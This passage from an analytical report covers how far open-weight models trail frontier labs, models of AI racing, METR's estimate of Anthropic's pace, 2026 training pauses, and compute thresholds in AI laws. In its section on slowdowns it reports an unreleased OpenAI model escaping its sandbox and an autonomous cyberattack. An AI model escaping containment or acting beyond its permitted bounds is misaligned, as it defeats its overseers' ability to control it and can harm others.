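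DeepSeek's denial is plausible. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have copied the original directly. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest its method works well enough without such copying, though he couldn't rule copying out entirely. A model identifying itself as another company's model is weak evidence of distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu note that it could have learned this from the web.

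Post-training also lets a follower improve without a new pretraining run. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer model by applying RL to an open base model. Moonshot further post-trained its own Kimi K3, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and released the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Its scores made it the strongest open-weight model.

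### How far open-weight models trail

Published estimates of the gap run from about two months to ten. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's parameters were published. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. R1 was 130 days behind by this measure, exactly the time since o1-preview's release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

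The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model and public closed models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
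| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first leading models for agent work | 4.8 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Scores on 9 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Scores on 8 benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows matters most. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, finds that open models do much worse when the test questions are secret. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by building RL environments that closely resemble the tests. Their team still prefers Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks. The estimates based on public tests are therefore probably too favourable to open models.

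It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average gap at three months, and its estimate for 2026 is four. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared. But Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. An updated version of R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, while Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. This trend rests on only three eras, and they chose different benchmarks for each.

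Followers now reach a given level sooner, but they are more releases behind when they do, because the leaders have also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues found an average of 120 days between major releases in the reasoning era and 51 days in the agent era. Catching up in 8.5 months in the reasoning era therefore meant being about two releases behind, and catching up in 4.8 months in the agent era meant being about three behind.

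All these estimates leave out unreleased models. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5. Adding a similar delay to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag would put it about six months behind the leaders' private work. But Moonshot also had its model before it published the parameters, so the gap between the two companies' private models would be somewhat smaller.

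Amodei's "crossover point" has lasted longer than he expected. Nearly two years after R1, and after a large rise in RL spending, several companies with smaller budgets than the leaders can still produce models that match the leaders' public ones from a few months earlier.

### What followers can't easily copy

A published method is of limited use without good tasks to train on. Patel and AJ give the example of Alibaba's Qwen, which was trained on fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL. Finding them took extensive filtering and many test runs, because each question had to be new to the model and hard enough for it to learn from, but not too hard for it to solve. A later stage covered more than 20 subjects, and Alibaba didn't disclose how many examples it used. Leading companies also hire people with doctorates to write questions and grading guides, which the companies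 keep private.

Tasks for agents are even harder to build. A computer-use environment may have to keep browsers and virtual machines running for hours without crashing, while the model tries actions that the environment's designers never expected.

Companies with popular products have another advantage because they can learn from what their users do. Patel and AJ call this user data ultimately the most important data for RL. This favours OpenAI and Anthropic over labs with few customers, but it also helps companies such as Cursor, which sees how programmers respond to its suggestions. A specialist company can use data from its own users to improve an open model in one field without paying to generate all its training data.

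Chips may be the hardest limit for Chinese developers. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem, but export bans on advanced chips were. The shortage affects running models for users as well as training them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity.

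Publishing the parameters is a way around this, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. But when customers pay a host instead of Moonshot, Moonshot may earn little from them, and it still has to pay for the experiments and training behind its next model.

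## What racing means, and whether flat pretraining runs show less of it

A leading AI company has reason to hurry because its rivals are only a few months behind. People who say that AI companies are racing may mean that the companies compete for customers, that each wants to reach some capability before the others, or that they accept more danger to be first. A company can do any one of these without the others, and outsiders would need different evidence for each.

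AI companies compete for customers as other businesses do, by cutting prices, matching each other's products and moving release dates. After DeepSeek's R1 appeared, OpenAI promised to "pull up some releases". The best evidence of this competition is a company changing its prices or schedule because of a rival's product. Companies could compete this way for years even if their models hardly improved.

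A company is usually said to be racing when it tries to reach a capability first because it expects second place to be worth much less. This can lead it to spend money on things no customer has asked for. OpenAI, for example, put thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours that others had solved prize problems. Secrecy is weaker evidence of racing, because a company that only wanted to protect its sales might also be secretive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Knowing whether a company would slow down if its rivals did would be more revealing.

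A company that accepted more risk would run shorter tests, use weaker safeguards or have fewer people working on safety, especially when a rival was close. Outsiders rarely see any of this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

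### A model of taking risks to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made a simple mathematical model of competitors who cut precautions to win. They assumed that the first team to build a very powerful AI would gain a lot from it, and that the AI could also cause a disaster. The model works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
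- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

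Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Suppose µ and e are both 1. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent.

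If every team knows the other teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough that the runner-up doesn't want to overtake it. If its lead in capability is Δ and enmity is e, it chooses a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it takes a 70 percent risk of disaster. With the same lead and enmity at 0.5, the runner-up has less to gain from winning, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6.

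The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with µ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but not always. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

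Teams in this model start with a fixed capability and choose only how careful to be, not how much compute to buy, so the danger can rise or fall while every training run stays the same size. Compute could still matter indirectly. If extra chips counted for much more than skipped precautions, the effect would be like a larger µ, and the race would be safer. If they helped the runner-up catch the leader, Δ would shrink and the race would be more dangerous.

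The model is also far simpler than the AI industry. It has one winner and one prize, whereas companies release new systems every few months and can recover from a bad one. It also treats every precaution as a disadvantage, which Anthropic's chief executive disputes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. If he is right, cutting safety doesn't always improve a company's score. But he is drawing on his own experience, and his company benefits from a reputation for safety. He also agrees that competition can push standards down.

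### The argument that developers raced less

The pause in pretraining growth suggests a hopeful argument:

1. The largest pretraining runs stopped growing.
2. The size of these runs measures how hard developers race.
3. So developers raced less.

Runs stopped growing only for certain developers and in certain years. After Grok-3, the largest known run hardly grew for the rest of 2025, but larger runs had returned by 2026. If run size is a measure of racing, the race picked up again in 2026.

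Companies also kept buying chips during the pause. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that this left more compute available relative to the size of training runs, so growth in their size "could come back with a vengeance". Going a year without larger runs is therefore a small sacrifice for a company that doubles its chips in the meantime.

Run size is a bad measure of racing because hurry can lead a company to choose a smaller run. A large run takes months and may have to wait for a new data centre. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year to release a scaled-up GPT-5, but it was under intense market pressure to release something better by the summer. It could do that with a reasoning model that needed less pretraining.

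Companies also differ in the resources they have. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that developers face a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. He thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a good model with Grok, because better algorithms are hard to find and money is easier to get. If so, the size of Grok 4's run partly reflected a shortage of good research methods, and it doesn't prove that xAI wanted to win more than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

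Even if run size measured effort perfectly, flat runs would show that effort had stopped increasing, not that it had fallen. A more modest version of the argument is that a lack of chips or data slowed everyone's progress, whatever they wanted, but the evidence from Anthropic is against this. The company scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes those scores and finds that Anthropic's models improved along a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the line in April 2026. Progress was therefore steady while pretraining growth paused, and then it sped up.

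### The argument that the race moved

People who think the race continued can make an argument with the same structure:

1. Total spending on research rose.
2. The purpose of the spending was to be first.
3. So the race moved out of pretraining and into other uses of compute.

Company accounts support the first claim, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The purpose of the spending is much harder to establish, because research budgets would also have grown with sales. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its research and development expense in 2025, so the expense fell from $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI had spent a fixed share of its revenue on research,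 its research budget would have grown by more than it did.

Money has also been easy to raise. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With that much cash, a company can pay for research projects it would otherwise have to postpone, whether or not it has close rivals.

The returns on research might also justify the spending on their own. Suppose $1 billion of extra research would bring in $1.5 billion of profit from better products. Even a company with no competitors would spend it. If the research would bring in only $0.6 billion of new profit, but without it a rival would take $0.7 billion of existing profit, the company would spend the money because of the rival, but only to keep its customers. A third company might expect the research to add or protect little profit, but approve it because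 it improves the chance of automating AI research before anyone else. All three companies would report the same $1 billion, so their reported spending wouldn't reveal their motives.

There is some direct evidence of purpose, though from only one company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would improve later AI, and that its business will lose to rivals if it fails. That is close to an admission that Anthropic wants to get there first. But a company selling shares has to warn investors about risks, so managers may think the danger of falling behind is smaller than the filing suggests.

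The timing of spending could also help show whether customers or rivals drive it. Spending should follow a company's own sales if customers drive it, but rise when the company falls behind if rivals do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending grew much faster than its revenue. This only weakly supports the idea that Anthropic was spending to catch up, because much of the increase went on expensive short-term rentals that it may have needed to serve customers.

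After 2025, the largest pretraining runs grew again while companies also spent more on RL and inference, so "moved" is not quite the right word. If rivalry drove all of this, companies began competing on RL and inference while still competing on pretraining.

### GPT-5, Colossus and a company that only serves

With GPT-5, OpenAI's final training run shrank, which would mean less racing, but its research spending rose, which would mean more. Market pressure explains both, because the quickest way to a better product was to run many experiments and then a fairly small final training run. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI was competing for customers and that such competition can shrink a training run. We can't tell from either number whether OpenAI took more risks with the model.

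SpaceX now develops the Grok models that xAI started. According to its share filing, quoted in Willison (2026), it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II cluster while renting capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to a competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. If the agreements run to the end, the 35 months at the full rate would total about $44 billion.

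SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, which a company determined to beat Anthropic would not normally do. The first Colossus cluster alone had about half the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for SpaceX's AI division at the end of 2025. But one month's full rent is about two and a half times what Grok 4 cost to train, so the deal could pay for a lot of SpaceX's own research. SpaceX could also take the chips back for a larger run of its own, because either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

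SpaceX was training Grok 5, so by run size it was still in the race, but it had also rented a large part of its chips to a competitor. These facts don't settle what SpaceX was trying to do. It may have wanted the best return on its hardware, or it may have needed cash to keep up. Giving up the rent to train a model sooner would be better evidence of racing.

SpaceX counts the clusters in this deal as capital spending, and Anthropic counts the rent as a compute cost, so adding the two together to measure the race counts the same chips twice.

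Finally, a company might double its serving capacity and stop developing models. Its chip purchases would rise, its pretraining runs would stop and its research budget would fall to almost nothing. It would still compete for customers but no longer try to reach new capabilities first. Fireworks, which runs other companies' open models for customers, has roughly this kind of business. Run size and research spending would both correctly indicate that such a company isn't racing. An outsider who looked at total compute could easily mistake it for a racer, because chip purchases don't reveal what the chips are for.

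### Release dates and testing time

Release frequency is a more direct measure of pace than spending. By SemiAnalysis's count, the average interval between major model releases has more than halved since the period of early reasoning models. But the interval depends on what counts as a major release, and a company can release the same improvement in one large step or several small ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that more frequent releases alone can make progress look faster. One of its corrections draws a straight line between each record-setting model and the next, as if the improvement had been gradual.

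The time between releases can be a misleading measure of progress. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's internal index, a gain that had previously taken the company about six months. Opus 4.7 followed nine days later but was back on the older, lower trend, so the nine-day gap is little evidence of how fast Anthropic was improving its best model.

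Companies also use their best models internally before they sell them. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares Anthropic's internal and public models using a chart from METR's assessment. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points. That lead is almost four months of progress at the trend of about 15.5 points a year before late 2025, or about two months at the faster rate since then. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, which is a better guide to the company's pace than the public release date.

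Public release dates can also depend on the government. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" only, then released it to everyone on July 9, 2026. The US government had asked for the limited preview so that it could assess the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). It had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These delays don't indicate that either company had become less eager to be first.

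Testing time best fits the risk-taking in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it needs a clear start and end. Counting from the end of training to the public release overstates it if employees were already using the model for research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer mark the start by sending an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact parameters, before testing begins. Testing time would then run from that date to the first internal use other than safety testing.

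Even an accurate figure for testing time would need context, because a new kind of model may need 60 days of tests where a small update needs 10, and a team with more staff and chips can finish the same tests sooner. The most useful comparison would be between similar models that one company released with and without a rival close behind. If the company tested for less time only when a rival was close, that would match the racing model's prediction.

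### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The most direct evidence on pace comes from METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded in November that, on tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

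The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

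Anthropic had calculated a similar figure in the spring. It found that growth had risen 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The 4.28-fold figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so METR's lower estimate, made with several more months of data, is more believable.

AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That summary doesn't mention that the result applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely the scores relate to more complicated work. Anthropic also redacted so much that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central conclusion.

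Still, the assessment is strong evidence against using run size to measure pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, a point Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This is compatible with a much larger training run for Mythos, because a run of about 10^27 FLOP would have been roughly on the industry's long-term trend. Growth in training compute would therefore have looked normal while Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled.

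But the acceleration doesn't prove that Anthropic was racing harder. METR tentatively attributes most of it to AI helping with the research, though others dispute that. If AI tools let the same researchers test twice as many ideas, progress speeds up even if nobody is more determined to win. To judge motive, we would need to know what Anthropic did with the extra speed, since it could have used some of it to test each model for longer.

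METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, offers a little evidence on that question. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company in a hurry might well interpret its own thresholds generously, but it might also make an honest mistake about a threshold that is hard to measure, and METR's finding doesn't distinguish between the two.

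### What a real slowdown would look like

Both OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that on August 18, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. ABC News' headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), limits the pause to "some" training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

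OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after that announcement, so customers would have noticed no slowdown. A company can pause the training of later models while finishing an earlier one, which means a pause in training and a major release can happen almost together.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over a rival. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will slow down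 to some extent without the rest of the industry, even when this puts it at some disadvantage.

The delay shows another weakness of run size as a measure of racing. When Anthropic trains the model, the run may be larger than any before it, but its FLOP total won't reflect the six-week delay.

How much the delay slows progress depends on what Anthropic does with the chips in the meantime. If it uses them for RL on its current models or for more experiments, much of the improvement will continue. If all progress instead stopped for six weeks, the company would lose about 3.3 index points, based on a rate of 28.8 points a year. Later models would arrive somewhat later, but progress would then continue at the same rate. A lasting return to the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year would create a shortfall that grows by about 13 points every year.

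Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the rule would apply on 56 days. Researchers could still use the previous model on those days, so they would lose only the new model's advantage over it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow Anthropic down more than either delay if the move is large and lasts.

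If a company really slowed down, the models its employees use would improve more slowly for a year or more, on several kinds of task, even though it had the chips and money to go faster. It would also test each model for longer before letting staff use it for research, and would keep doing so when a rival moved ahead. A chip shortage could also slow improvement, but companies would probably speed up again once they had more chips. If one company slowed down and its rivals passed it, the frontier might hardly slow at all.

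Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so American companies could not slow down for years without losing their lead. Lifland concludes that such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful choices can make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, which data on run sizes and research budgets can't settle.

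## Laws and slowdown proposals that count training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When pretraining used nearly all of a model's training compute, it mattered little whether a law also counted other stages. Now that some developers use as much compute for RL as for pretraining, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which stages the law counts.

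### Which stages go into the total

Both laws count more than pretraining compute. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, tells developers in its AI Act guidelines to count all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. That includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. RL also updates parameters, so its compute belongs in the European total.

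Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^25 on RL. Neither stage alone reaches California's threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model. The European presumption already applied after pretraining. If each stage used a tenth as much compute, the model would cross the European threshold only when both stages were counted.

Whether generating rollouts counts as training compute could change the answer. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so a model that trains on a third of the tokens it generates uses half of its RL compute for generation. A company that left generation out would report 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold. SB 53 mentions RL without dividing it into parts, so the natural reading is that generation counts. It probably counts in Europe too, since rollouts are text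 that a model generates for training.

The two laws differ more clearly on synthetic data, because Orrick's list for SB 53 doesn't mention it. A model with a trillion active parameters would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, about the amount of synthetic text in K2-Horizon's pretraining data. That is twice the European threshold, not counting the compute used to train the new model.

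Both laws count operations instead of dollars, so RL counts for less than its cost would suggest. Beam's main RL run took more than twice as many chip-hours as its pretraining. But if the chips ran at 5 percent utilization during RL, that run performed about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 3.3 × 10^24 of pretraining. The two stages together would stay below even the European threshold. The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in an annex to its guidelines, one based on hardware and the other on architecture. The hardware method depends heavily on utilization, so it is hard to apply to RL without good records.

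European rules also depend on who does the later training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) states that a model legally remains the same model when its original developer improves it, before or after release. A different company takes on a provider's obligations only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In the example above, an outside company that did the 3 × 10^25 FLOP of RL would become a provider, because that is 37.5 percent of the pretraining compute. If it used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 31 percent, it would not, even though the total would still exceed 10^26 FLOP.

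The one-third rule spares small companies from paperwork, but it is a poor test of whether a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly and materially changed an open-weight model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's R1 is a more extreme case, since its RL took only a few percent of the compute used to train its base model.

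### Compute spent after release

Neither law counts the compute used when a finished model thinks for longer. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents, for instance, added nothing to the training compute of the model they ran on. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* points out that a model trained below a threshold could reach advanced capabilities later if someone uses enough compute to run it.

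*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the consequences of extra inference depend on where companies use it. If they use it mainly to answer users, the capability a user gets would depend more on how much they can pay for each answer. Open-weight models would become less important, and stealing a closed model's parameters would be less useful, because anyone who obtains a model still has to pay to run it. The first models to match human workers would have a smaller effect if they were expensive to run. Developers would also have less need for power-intensive data centres, and training compute thresholds would no longer work well for governing AI.

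Ord thinks the effects are harder to predict if companies instead use inference during training. A company could let a model reason at great length, train the next model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. Ord considers this a possible form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The thresholds would still count much of this compute, so inference after release undermines them most.

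At the rough ten-to-one exchange rate between training and inference, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, might perform some tasks as well as one trained with 9 × 10^25. This substitution wouldn't work for problems the model almost never solves, which probably include many of the tasks regulators worry about most. Ord's October 2025 revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, is more cautious. For example, it says open-weight models would become only "somewhat" less important.

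### Keeping, adjusting or replacing the thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether its model will cross it. SB 53 applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so its duties can begin before there is a finished model to test. Outsiders can also roughly check a company's compute figure against its chips and electricity use.

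Training compute also remains a fair guide to capability. More pretraining makes RL more productive, and the leading companies returned to larger runs in 2026 even though they could have relied on RL and inference alone. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most appropriate measure for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

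A fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. Amodei guessed that training cost falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a model as good as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, which is below both thresholds. The EU can partly remedy this because the Commission can also designate models under its threshold. California is less flexible. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's technology department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, which would have to change the law.

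SB 53 already uses revenue alongside compute: its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frontier developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company can't lower its revenue by moving compute from pretraining to RL. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory could build a powerful model before it sold anything.

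A threshold based on research spending would cover such a laboratory. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and uses revenue and spending to identify very large developers. Quartz (2026) reports the thresholds as more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending. OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more than that. MiniMax and Z.ai probably fell short in the periods their listing documents covered.

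A law could also depend on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Such tests are the closest measure of the risk, but they can't be run until the model exists. The results also depend on how much inference compute the testers allow, as o1's maths scores showed, so the law would have to set that amount or require tests at several levels. It therefore makes sense to use compute to choose which models to test, and then base developers' obligations on the results.

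### A limit on pretraining loss

Proposals to slow development raise a similar problem, because a company can respond to a limit on one activity by doing more of another. On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

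The letter would not itself limit pretraining, RL or inference. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed, which could require limits on any of the three. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what the term means in practice and warns that, unless this is settled, policymakers may rush to adopt a flawed version.

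In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed tracking perplexity, which is another way to express pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would agree not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a FLOP cap, a limit on loss would also restrict a company that reached the same loss with less compute through better methods. But the base model's loss doesn't change when the company adds RL or lets the finished model think for longer.

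OpenAI's history shows how much this leaves out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through post-training and reasoning.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss misses the gains from RL, companies can shift the number through their choice of training data or test format, and a limit could push development toward RL, which might be more dangerous. The summary gives these scores on Anthropic's capability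 index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

At the same loss, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, as much as Anthropic's models gained in a year before late 2025. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

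Anthropic has its own reason to dislike a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which lowers the average loss per token. If one company's model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 900. If another company's model splits it into 1,300 tokens, the same total averages 0.69. That is within the 0.68 to 0.70 range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, although the second model predicts the text no better. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also have to agree on the test text.

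### How much progress would continue under a cap

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast models get better when pretraining loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted this relationship:

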